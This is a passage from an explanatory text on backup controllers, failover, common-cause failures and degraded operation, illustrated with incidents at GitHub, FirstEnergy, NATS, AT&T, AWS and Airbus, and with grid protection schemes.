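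A primary controller and a single backup cannot form a majority once they lose contact. Johansson and colleagues examined a design that adds a tie-breaker, which can be as simple as a network switch that answers test messages. The primary must stay in contact with the tie-breaker to remain in charge. When the primary's heartbeats stop, the backup tests its own connection to the tie-breaker and takes over only if it gets an answer.

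The researchers tested the design with a model checker, a program that works through every sequence of events a model allows. In three of the seven failure scenarios, both controllers could become primary at the same time. In one, two switches failed at once, taking down both networks. The backup treated the loss of both networks as proof that the primary had failed, and a shortcut in the design let it skip the tie-breaker. In another, a brief disturbance blocked the heartbeats and then cleared, so the tie-breaker answered the backup normally while the primary was still running.

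### Leases and numbered commands

Johansson and colleagues removed the shortcut and added a *lease*, which is permission to control that expires unless the holder renews it. The tie-breaker records when the primary last made contact, and the backup checks that record before taking over. The model checker found no case of two primaries in the revised design, although this result applies to a model rather than to working equipment.

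With a lease, nobody has to reach the old controller to switch it off, because it must stop by itself if it cannot renew the lease. The backup has to wait for the lease to expire before taking over, so a ten-second lease can lengthen the gap in control by up to ten seconds.

The old controller may also fail to detect that its lease has expired. Kleppmann describes a program that obtains a lease and then freezes, for example while the computer clears unused data from its memory. Such pauses have sometimes lasted minutes. When the program resumes, another may hold the lease, but the first still makes the change it was about to make. Checking the lease just before sending a command does not solve the problem, because the program can freeze between the check and the command. The network can also deliver an old command late. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub, a website where programmers store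 and share code, in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

His solution is to number the commands. The service that grants leases gives each new holder a higher number, and the holder attaches it to every command. If the old controller has number 33 and the new one has 34, a device that has received a command marked 34 will reject anything marked 33, however late it arrives. Because the device checks the number itself, safety no longer depends on clocks or on the old controller to stop sending commands.

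However, a device that has not yet received a command from the new controller will still accept number 33. The new controller therefore has to contact every device before it can assume the old one has lost control. It also cannot undo anything the old one has already done, which matters more for a missile launch than for a change to a file.

Network equipment has used a similar method for years. The Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification Version 1.3.2* (2013) lets several controllers connect to one network switch and one of them lead. A controller sends a number with its request to lead, and the switch rejects the request if it has already received a higher number. Otherwise, the switch accepts the new leader and limits the old one to read-only access. The standard also allows controllers to share full access as equals without this check, so the protection works only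 if the operator avoids that option.

An OpenFlow switch that loses contact with every controller either keeps applying its existing rules until they expire or works as an ordinary switch without a controller, depending on its settings.

### What the new controller needs to know

A backup can recover some information from sensors. A BUIC centre, for instance, could find a bomber on its own radar, but the radar would not show which fighter SAGE had already sent to intercept it. The old controller has to pass on records of its past decisions before it fails.

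In Raft, the leader confirms a change only after a majority of the servers have stored it. Confirmed changes therefore survive if a minority of the servers fail, but messages between the servers delay every change. Copying records at intervals is faster, but a failure loses any changes made since the last copy.

Choosing the backup in advance also saves time. *dSDiVN* (Alioua, Senouci and Moussaoui, 2017) describes a network for vehicles on roads without fixed radio equipment. One vehicle in each group acts as controller, names its successor, and regularly sends it a compressed copy of its records. The other vehicles already know which vehicle to contact if the controller fails. In a simulation with a five-second failure, a network without a backup delivered fewer and fewer messages until its controller returned. A network that chose a replacement only after the failure recovered sooner,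 but its deliveries still dropped briefly while it elected a new controller and brought it up to date.

### Gradual and abrupt switches

A new controller may use very different settings from the old one, and switching to them all at once can disturb the equipment. *Holonic Graceful Transitions Across Centralized, Decentralized, Distributed, and Local Control* (Rafy, Patari and Srivastava, 2026) addresses this problem in local power networks with many solar panels and batteries. These devices can help hold the voltage steady by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth in the network without doing useful work.

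In one system, each device has a small controller that can follow a central supervisor, coordinate with its neighbours, follow the leader of a temporary zone, or act on its own measurements alone. The controller chooses between these modes using scores for voltage problems, spare capacity, communication quality and signs of false data. If only its own data look wrong, it works alone. If its neighbours are affected too, it joins a zone or turns to the central supervisor.

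Several mechanisms smooth the change. The controller keeps its stored values instead of restarting. A timer sets a minimum period between changes, so that it does not switch back and forth. Limits on each command keep it within the device's capacity and restrict how far it can move in one step. The controller also blends the old command with the new one:

command = (1 − β) × old command + β × new command

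Here β rises from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps. Suppose the old command is to supply 40 units of reactive power and the new one is to absorb 20. An abrupt switch changes the output by 60 units at once, while a six-step blend changes it by ten units per step. The voltage responds roughly in proportion, so each step would disturb it about a sixth as much as the abrupt switch.

Rafy and colleagues tested the system with Raspberry Pi computers as the controllers and a simulated power network. They first disturbed the voltage readings from one area. Under purely central control, the voltage there swung repeatedly, while the adaptive system formed a zone around the affected devices and kept the swings within limits. In the second test, they spread a communication fault over several areas. The controllers moved from coordinating with neighbours to central control, which greatly reduced message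 traffic without causing growing swings. In the third test, they fed false voltage readings to one controller. It switched to working alone, its neighbour carried on as before, and the voltage at the attacked device was better than when the controller did not switch.

These tests support changing the method of control during a disturbance, but they do not show how much the gradual switch contributed. The researchers never made the same change abruptly for comparison, so they calculated the advantage in the example from their formula rather than measuring it. None of the three tests involved the loss of the central supervisor.

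Blending is also suitable only if the old command was tolerable. If the old controller was sending harmful commands, a six-step blend would keep partly applying them for another five steps. An abrupt switch is better when the old command is more dangerous than the jolt it causes.

### Returning control

In October 2018, maintenance on network equipment cut the link between GitHub's data centres on the east and west coasts of the United States for 43 seconds. Copies of the program that managed GitHub's databases, running on the west coast and in a separate cloud service in the east, formed a majority and moved control to the west. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), users then had 24 hours and 11 minutes of degraded service.

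The vote had worked, leaving only one site in charge. But before the failover, the eastern databases had accepted a few seconds of changes that they had not copied west. When the link returned, the applications began writing new changes to the western databases. Each coast now held changes that the other lacked, so GitHub could not safely return control to the east. It lost no user data in the end, but its staff had to reconcile some records by hand.

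A one-minute timeout would probably have avoided the failover. With it, GitHub would have accepted a gap of up to a minute in a real failure to avoid a day of disruption after a false alarm. The right timeout therefore depends on how hard it is to fail back, as well as how long the system can go without a controller.

GitHub decided to stop its software from moving control between regions automatically, according to InfoQ (2018). It also planned to have three sites share everyday work, so that it could lose one without users noticing. Until that was ready, someone would presumably have had to approve a move between regions.

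Failback, the return of control to a repaired controller, is safer when that controller first rejoins as a backup and copies everything it missed. Staff can then choose a quiet time to return control. In the industrial design that Johansson and colleagues studied, a controller that has given up its role after losing contact stays out of service until a person confirms the repair. If the return were automatic, control could move back and forth each time an intermittent fault appeared to clear.

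### What coverage is worth

Suppose the primary controller and its backup each work with probability 0.99 when needed, and that they fail independently. The primary fails with probability 0.01. The backup then saves the system only if the failover succeeds, with probability c, and the backup itself works. The probability of losing control is therefore:

0.01 × (1 − 0.99c)

| Coverage (c) | Probability of losing control |
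|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 |
| 0.5 | 0.0051 |
| 0.9 | 0.0011 |
| 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.0001 |

With perfect coverage, the system loses control only if both controllers fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Reducing coverage to 0.9 raises the probability of losing control to 0.0011, about 11 times as high. Failed failovers account for 0.0010 of this, and the backup's own faults for the rest.

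At a coverage of 0.9, a more reliable backup reduces the probability of losing control only slightly. A backup that never broke down would lower it from 0.00109 to 0.00100. Adding a third controller would lower it to about 0.00101, if a failed first failover leaves the system without control. Raising coverage to 0.99 would reduce the probability by more than 80%. The calculation leaves out false failovers and common-cause failures, so the real probability would be higher.

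### Drills and deliberate faults

Engineers estimate coverage by causing failures on purpose and counting how often the backup takes over. In a planned drill, staff switch to the backup at an agreed time. In fault injection, they stop a machine, cut a link or corrupt some data and see whether the system responds correctly. After 2018, GitHub planned more fault injection, along with chaos engineering, which causes such failures in a working service to find its weaknesses.

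Showing that coverage is high takes many trials. If coverage were only 0.9, a run of 29 successful failovers would still happen about 5 per cent of the time, so an organisation that held one drill a year would need 29 years without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that coverage is at least 0.9. To show that it is at least 0.99, the organisation would need 299 successes in a row. Software can run that many tests in a day or so, but control room staff cannot.

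The tests also have to resemble real failures. Shiozaki and Nakamura stopped the leader 1,000 times, but always by suspending it completely, which a heartbeat detects easily. Their results provide little evidence about a leader that slows down or sends wrong answers. A model checker can examine rare combinations that drills are unlikely to produce, but it covers only the failures its users have included in the model.

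A planned drill usually does not test detection, because everyone knows when the switch will happen. If 98 per cent of drills succeed but staff or software would notice only 90 per cent of real failures in time, the backup would take over successfully in about 88 per cent of real failures. Managers also tend to schedule drills for quiet periods, when even a slow backup can keep up, as London's paper system did in April 2017.

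People tend to overrate an unused backup because it has no record of failure, but its faults stay hidden until someone needs it. If a standby has a 1 per cent chance each month of developing a hidden fault, it has only a 79 per cent chance of working after two years without a test. Monthly tests and repairs would keep that chance at about 99 per cent. Staff also get out of practice, as BT discovered when its team had to follow an unfamiliar procedure during an emergency.

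One remedy is to alternate control regularly between the primary and the backup. Each switch then tests the failover, the failback and the backup's capacity under a normal load. With coverage of 0.9, an organisation that switched every month should expect about one failed switch a year, but it would happen at a time the staff had chosen, with the old controller still working and able to resume control.

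## Why do backups fail together with the system they protect?

A primary controller and its backup often don't fail independently, because both may run the same program, read the same data or depend on the same supplier. The calculation of what coverage is worth assumed independent failures. The beta-factor model gives a rough estimate of how much the dependence matters.

### The beta-factor model

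Suppose each of two units fails with probability q when needed. A share β of those failures comes from causes that hit both units, and the rest strike each unit separately. The pair is lost if a shared cause occurs or if both units happen to fail on their own, so the probability of losing both is about:

βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the probability that both units fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. That is about 11 times the 0.0001 for units that fail independently, even though nine in ten failures affect only one unit.

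| β | Both of two units fail | All of three units fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The last column is calculated on the assumption that a shared cause disables all three units. A third unit cuts the risk a hundredfold when β is zero but hardly changes it when β is 0.1. At that higher value, spending money on removing shared causes reduces the risk more than spending it on another spare.

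Measuring β is difficult because double failures are rare. If one failure in ten were shared (β = 0.1), an operator who recorded 20 failures would still have a 12 per cent chance of seeing no shared ones. β also depends on the kind of fault. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that engineers generally accept that hardware parts wear out independently, but that this does not automatically hold for software. If two copies of one program receive an input that the program always mishandles, both fail, so β for that fault is 1.

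### A standby that inherited the fault

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread across parts of the north-eastern United States and Canada. It began in the area served by FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The company's control room relied on a computer system that collected readings from the grid and sounded an alarm when equipment needed attention. According to The Register (2004), a coding error let two processes write to the same data at once, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The last valid alarm arrived at 14.14.

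Unprocessed readings piled up, and at 14.41 the server running the alarm program failed. A hot standby took over automatically, as designed. But the failover transferred the alarm program in its stalled state, and the standby failed 13 minutes later.

Technicians restarted the first server by 15.08. Their checks showed every program running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms had come back. The system had no alarm for the loss of its own alarms, so the operators took the silence to mean the grid was healthy. When a neighbouring company telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, the operators dismissed the report.

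The control room told the technicians about the missing alarms at 15.42. By then three major power lines had touched overgrown trees and shut down. The technicians and operators discussed restarting the whole computer system from scratch, the only step that could have cleared the fault. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left them with even less information.

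NERC, the North American body responsible for grid reliability, rejects the failed alarm program as a cause of the blackout in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). The report attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. This is partly fair, because the system kept collecting accurate readings, and operators who knew the alarms had failed could have searched the screens by hand. But with both servers down, a screen that normally refreshed within three seconds could take 59 seconds to do so.

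The standby would probably have done better if it had restarted the alarm program instead of inheriting its frozen state. The error occurred only when two processes collided at a particular moment, which was unlikely to happen again right away. A clean restart can therefore avoid repeating a timing error even with identical software, but it does not help with an input that the software always mishandles.

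### One flight plan and two computers

Britain's air traffic control had that second problem on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday, when its operator, NATS, lost automatic processing of flight plans for about six hours. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British aviation, appointed an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

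Before a flight plan reaches the controllers, a program picks out the part of the route that crosses British airspace. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added waypoints to this plan. The program found the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace, then looked for an exit point that also appeared in the airline's original plan. It rejected two candidates that Eurocontrol had added. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the program produced a route that left British airspace before entering it.

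The designers had programmed the system to stop in such a case, so that no corrupt data could reach a controller. The primary system disconnected itself, and the secondary took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. This took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware.

The plan stayed at the front of a queue that released a message only after successful processing, so each time engineers reconnected the program, the queue sent the plan again and the program stopped again. The error log did not identify the plan. NATS called the manufacturer more than four hours after the failure, and the manufacturer's engineers took about half an hour to work out that moving the plan into a separate queue would fix the problem. Meanwhile, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour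 by hand, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour, so NATS had to restrict flights. The panel found no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

NATS reports that its requirements included logic for handling two waypoints with the same code, but the manufacturer inadvertently left it out of the program. The system then processed more than 15 million plans before receiving one with the combination that exposed the gap.

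NATS told the panel that stopping was the safest response, because the program could not determine whether one plan or many were faulty. Skipping a plan could also have left a controller without information about a real aircraft. These are good reasons for the primary to stop, but they do not justify giving the same plan to a secondary with the same logic. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have prevented this. Both companies said that the secondary was mainly there to cover hardware failures, which an identical copy is well suited to do.

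### The update that reached 114 switches

A network with many sites can fail in the same way. In January 1990, AT&T's American long-distance telephone network used 114 large switches of one type. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reports that the company had loaded new software into all of them in mid-December. The update was meant to let switches reach a backup signalling network more quickly if the main one had problems.

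*AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) relays the company's official account of the crash on 15 January. At about 14.30, a switch in New York had a minor hardware fault and stopped taking new calls for four to six seconds while it recovered. It notified the connected switches, which marked it as out of service. When it recovered, it began sending them calls again, and a processor in each receiving switch started to update its record of which switches were available.

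The new software left that processor vulnerable for several seconds during the update. If two call messages from New York arrived less than a hundredth of a second apart, they damaged some of its data, and the processor went out of service to restart. Each switch had a duplicate processor, which took over the traffic. It ran the same software, so a second pair of closely spaced messages could disable it too, cutting the switch off from the signalling network.

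The failures then spread from switch to switch, triggered by messages from ordinary telephone calls. Traffic was lighter than on a normal Monday. Engineers stabilised the network by suspending signalling on the backup links, so that fewer messages reached the processors, and cleared the last link at 23.30. The next day AT&T went back to the previous version of the software.

Baran's case for using many cheap parts depended on those parts failing independently. An enemy would have needed many weapons to disable AT&T's switches one by one, but the update removed that independence by giving them all the same weakness.

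A staged update might have contained the damage by leaving the old software in some switches while engineers watched the others. But they would have had to watch for about a month, because the flaw stayed hidden that long.

### Backups that got in each other's way

In the three earlier cases, the backup failed to help. On 19 October 2025, redundant programs caused a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other organisations. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how this happened.

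DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Computers find it through DNS, which converts names into numerical addresses. An AWS program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan of addresses for DynamoDB, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Each copy works independently in a separate group of data centres, so that the loss of one group does not stop the updates.

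Shortly before midnight, Pacific time, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many more plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest. The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main entry in the directory and replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor had finished its updates and was deleting plans much older than its own, including the one the delayed Enactor had just put into force. The deletion left the directory with no addresses for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia, one of AWS's main regions. It also left the records in a state that prevented all three Enactors from applying another plan, so engineers had to make the repair by hand.

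The delayed Enactor had relied on an outdated check, like the frozen program in Kleppmann's example. His remedy would have prevented the overwriting because the directory would have rejected the older plan. Running a single Enactor would also have prevented the race between copies, but its failure would have stopped the updates. The beta-factor model leaves out such failures because it assumes that adding a backup does not create new ways to fail.

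AWS restored the addresses by 02.25, but related problems lasted until the following afternoon. The system that starts new virtual machines holds a lease on each physical server, and many leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out. The engineers had no established procedure for this.

AWS's support site moved to another region as planned, but a component that supplied customers' account details was returning invalid answers, and the site blocked legitimate users. AWS had designed the site to bypass that component if it failed to respond, but not if it returned invalid answers.

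### What distance can and cannot protect

| Failure | What the operator had separated | What the backups shared |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | Switches across the country, each with duplicate processors | A software update |
| FirstEnergy, 2003 | Two servers | The stalled alarm program |
| NATS, 2023 | Rooms, power supplies and data feeds | Software and the flight plan |
| AWS, 2025 | Three groups of data centres | Software and the set of address plans |

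Dispersal protects against damage in one place, such as from a fire, a power cut or a missile. In all four cases the equipment was undamaged, apart from the minor fault in New York. The problem spread through something the sites shared, so moving them further apart would have made no difference.

AWS customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them, although changes were slow to pass between those copies and the ones in Northern Virginia. But one method of logging in to Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, had a hidden dependency on a component in Northern Virginia, so it stopped working in every region for about an hour and a half. Customers who relied on that method could have lost access to all their work in Redshift, even if they had spread it over several regions.

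A shared supplier can also slow the recovery. The same company had made both NATS's flight plan program and the message system that fed it, and its engineers understood the interaction between the two better than NATS's own engineers did. A fault that affected several of the company's customers at once would have left them all waiting for the same few experts.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

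If identical backups share their mistakes, the natural remedy is to make the backup different, which engineers call *diversity*. In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a program from the same specification. All the programs run on the same data, and the system uses the majority answer. With three programs, a mistake in one does no harm as long as the other two are right.

The reliability claimed for this method depended on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified missile defence system, each designed to examine radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one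 another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But several programs failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. In some cases eight failed together. If programs this reliable had failed independently, the chance of that happening even once in a million tests would have been less than one in a trillion. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

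On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million cases. If three such programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together in about 1.5 cases per million. Knight and Leveson later reported about 40 for groups of three. Using three different programs thus cut failures to roughly a seventeenth, which is valuable, but independence would have cut them to less than a four-hundredth.

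Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as the boundary between two conditions. In questionnaires, the students named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the most difficult. Some mistakes that looked nothing alike and were in unrelated parts of the programs still coincided, because the same unusual input exposed them.

### Objections to the experiment

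Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

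Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They said the 200 cases were a test that programs had to pass to enter the experiment, and that the students had already done their own testing. They also objected to counting identical faults, because a vote fails when programs go wrong on the same input, even if their mistakes differ. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures coincided.

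The best answer to the complaint about students is an experiment by a team led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included one of the critics. The team tested 20 programs written with a method close to the one the critics recommended. It also found that the programs did not fail independently, but the departure from independence was smaller than in the earlier experiment. A single program failed in about 6,000 cases per million and groups of three in about 200, compared with roughly 110 if their failures had been independent. Better methods may therefore reduce the overlap, but the two experiments used different problems, so we cannot tell from them why the results differed.

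One of the critics, Mark Joseph, objected to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a group as failed when most of its programs were wrong, but if the wrong answers differ, no majority forms and the system gives no wrong output. They replied that a system that produces nothing when it should act has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe default. Swedish State Railways ran two different signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if they disagreed. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its wing slats and flaps, which disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart, because the crew could still land safely without them. Detecting a disagreement was enough in both cases, but it would not be enough for a system that has to keep directing interceptors.

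It is hard to prove that two versions are different enough for the most dangerous uses. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that versions fail independently at the very high reliability these uses require. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a joint failure, and aircraft and nuclear reactors need far lower rates.

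### The price of being different

Writing N independent versions of a program costs around N times as much as writing one, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). It adds that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with many versions again, although programs from similar models may share their errors.

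NATS told the CAA's panel that the main obstacle to using different software in a backup was the cost of developing it, integrating it and proving it safe. NATS does pay for such diversity in its most critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft, but knew of no other air traffic service that did so for flight plans. Different software also adds continuing costs, because every later change has to go into both versions and staff have to understand two systems.

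Comparing versions also needs care, because two correct programs can do the same arithmetic in a different order and get slightly different answers. Knight and Leveson had to give all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers so that tiny discrepancies would not count as failures, but sharing that function creates a small common-cause risk.

NATS could not have counted on a second flight plan program to prevent its 2023 failure. The existing program's specification already required it to handle duplicate waypoints, and the manufacturer said that coding the solution had been more complex than expected. The 27 programs suggest that independent teams are most likely to err together on difficult parts like this.

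Having people enter flight plans by hand differs more from the main system than running a second program does. NATS estimated that matching 80 per cent of the computer's capacity by hand during the seven busiest months would take about 200 more staff and £10.75 million a year. Over the five years between the system's introduction and its failure, that comes to about £54 million, less than the disruption cost. But one failure is a poor guide to how often such failures will happen, and NATS expected so much typing to introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that the extra staffing was unjustified on both safety and cost grounds.

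Cheaper measures can remove particular shared causes of failure without a second full system. Within weeks of the failure, NATS added a filter to stop similar flight plans from reaching the program. An operator can also keep the previous version of its software ready on the standby, which could have helped AT&T. The old version will lack recent improvements and may contain faults since fixed, but it will not contain mistakes introduced by the latest update.

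## How much should a system do in degraded operation?

A backup that does less than the primary controller can be simpler, need fewer inputs and share fewer of its faults. But the system will lack the omitted functions in an emergency. SAGE's planners ranked six levels of operation, from full control down to squadrons acting alone. Power grids and airliners have similar rankings and have fallen back to lower levels in real emergencies.

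### What a grid leaves to local devices

Grid operators and electricity markets decide centrally how much each power station should produce and revise those decisions every few minutes. That is too slow when a large station suddenly disconnects, so devices at other stations and substations act first, using their own measurements.

The most useful of these measurements is frequency. European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second, and all the large generators turn in step. If consumption exceeds generation, they slow down together. Each turbine has a governor, which opens the steam or water valve as the speed falls. Its *droop* setting determines how far:

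extra output = rated output × (frequency drop ÷ 50) ÷ droop

With a droop of 5 per cent, a 400-megawatt generator adds 16 megawatts when the frequency falls by 0.1 Hz. The frequency is nearly the same everywhere on the grid, so each governor can detect a shortage from the speed of its own generator's shaft, and thousands of governors can share the work of covering it without exchanging messages.

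If the governors cannot cover the shortage, automatic switches called relays disconnect customers in blocks. The European Union's grid codes set these thresholds for continental Europe:

| Frequency | What the codes require |
|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz | Reserves for frequency control reach full output within 30 seconds |
| 49.0 Hz | Relays disconnect the first 5 per cent of demand |
| 48.0 Hz | Relays complete the last mandatory step, with about 45 per cent of demand disconnected in total |
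| 47.5 Hz | Generators must stay connected for at least 30 minutes at any frequency down to this level |

In a power shortage, relays disconnect customers before generators are allowed to disconnect, because each lost generator would make the shortage worse. Britain has its own thresholds for disconnecting customers, and its relays acted at the first one in August 2019. More than a million customers lost power for nearly an hour, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), while the rest of the grid kept running.

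A grid can also split into islands that each run on their own generators. In the microgrid model described earlier, Barani and colleagues include a level between normal operation and complete isolation, in which several microgrids lose the main grid but stay connected to one another. A microgrid whose uses for electricity are less valuable than a neighbour's can then cut those uses and sell the neighbour the power. An isolated microgrid has only its own generators and whatever charge its batteries held when the link failed. It therefore needs reserves in place before the emergency, and these cost money during normal operation.

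### Three sets of rules for flying an airliner

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The program that converts one into the other is a *control law*. Airbus airliners such as the A320 and A330 have three, and the aircraft changes from one to the next as it loses computers or reliable sensor data. Details vary with the model and the failure, but the main differences are these:

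| Function | Normal law | Alternate law | Direct law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the force of a manoeuvre | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection against stalling | Firm limit | Warning, sometimes with a nose-down push the pilot can override | Warning only |
| Protection against excessive speed | Automatic | Weaker or absent | Warning only |
| Limits on pitch and bank | Yes | No | No |
| Automatic trim, which holds the nose steady | Yes | Yes | No |

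In direct law, the control surfaces move roughly in proportion to the stick. The pilot can do almost anything with the aircraft, including stall or overstress it.

The designers remove protections because a protection that acts on bad data can itself be dangerous. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false readings of the angle at which the wing met the air. The flight computers, still in normal law, twice pushed the nose down. More than 100 people were injured when they hit the cabin ceiling or fittings.

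But removing a protection gives the crew more to do just when something has gone wrong. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, another A330, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law, which lacks firm stall protection. One pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that valid speed readings had returned within about a minute, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight. With valid readings, normal law would probably have stopped the pilot from holding the aircraft in a stall. Choosing not to restore a lost function automatically can therefore matter as much as choosing to remove it.

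The backup computers are also simpler. In a 1993 paper on the A320, A330 and A340, Airbus engineers Brière and Traverse describe the A330's three primary computers, which can run all three laws, and its two secondary computers, which run only direct law. The two types use different processors and software. Direct law needs little more than the position of the stick, so false airspeed readings cannot affect it. A simpler program also has fewer combinations of conditions to test.

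The A320 has one more level below direct law. If all the computers stop, the pilots can still control the rudder and tailplane trim mechanically. Airbus intended this backup for keeping the aircraft level while the pilots try to restart the computers, not for flying a whole journey.

### A monitor and a simple controller

Airbus's laws change when equipment or data fail. *Runtime assurance*, also called the Simplex architecture, can act when nothing has broken but the primary controller is about to do something dangerous. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design in which a complex controller does the everyday work, a monitor checks the state of the system, and a simple controller takes over if the monitor detects that waiting longer could be unsafe. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller used control laws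 based on those of the older 747.

Engineers have to prove much less than if the complex controller ran alone. They need to show that the simple controller can keep the system safe from any state in a defined set, called the *recoverable* states, and that the monitor always switches to the simple controller before the system leaves that set. The proof holds even if the complex controller is too complicated to verify or changes every week.

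A car approaching a fixed obstacle shows how to find the switching boundary. Its simple controller only brakes. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the deceleration the brakes can guarantee. The car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so it is recoverable if d ≥ v²/(2b).

The monitor has to switch earlier, because it checks only at intervals and the brakes take time to work. Let T be the longest time that could pass before the brakes take effect if the monitor does nothing until its next check. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at its maximum rate, a, throughout that time. The car then travels vT + aT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + aT. The monitor can safely wait only if:

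d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

Suppose T is half a second and a is 2 metres per second squared (m/s²). The guaranteed braking is 5 m/s² on a dry road and 3 m/s² on a wet one.

| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Switching distance, dry | Switching distance, wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 17 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 54 m | 84 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 111 m | 175 m |

The guarantee holds only if the figures behind it are correct. If the monitor uses the dry boundary on a wet road, a car travelling at 20 m/s could hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s. Using the wet boundary all year would prevent that, but on dry days the car would brake 30 metres earlier than necessary. The designer therefore either gives up some service for safety when setting the boundary or pays for a sensor that measures the road.

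The method also depends on having a safe state to aim for and a way to measure the distance from it. Stopping is a reasonable aim for a car on an empty road but less so in a tunnel with a lorry close behind. If the monitor and the complex controller use the same faulty distance sensor, both will be wrong. The monitor can prevent only the harms its designers have written into the boundary, so this one would not stop the car from driving into a river.

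### The case against local autonomy

Local autonomy suits governors because the action that relieves one generator also helps the rest of the grid. Other local devices protect themselves in ways that put more strain on nearby equipment. Identical devices can also cause problems by all responding at the same time. German rules once required small solar installations to disconnect if the frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, which was harmless when there were few of them. By the time there were hundreds of thousands, a modest rise could have switched off several gigawatts at once, and in 2012 the government ordered the operators of local distribution networks to have the settings changed.

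Local rules are also hard to correct. A central operator can change one program, but the German correction required work on equipment in farms and houses across the country. The operator may not know what the local devices are doing.

These objections are strongest for voltage, which differs from place to place and depends mainly on how much reactive power nearby equipment supplies and absorbs. As *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) explains, voltage trouble therefore tends to stay local, while frequency trouble spreads quickly across the whole grid. A device's own voltage measurement is not enough to predict how its response will affect the system. On 28 April 2025, responses of this kind helped cut off power to mainland Spain and Portugal.

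### What local devices did in the Iberian blackout

An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its final report on the blackout in March 2026. In its summary, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel called it the first of its kind caused by overvoltage and found no single root cause.

In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid swung back and forth. According to POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reducing Spanish exports and reconnecting lines. This agreed procedure worked, but it also raised the voltage. A long high-voltage line produces reactive power whenever it is switched on and consumes more of it as the current rises, so lightly loaded lines leave a surplus.

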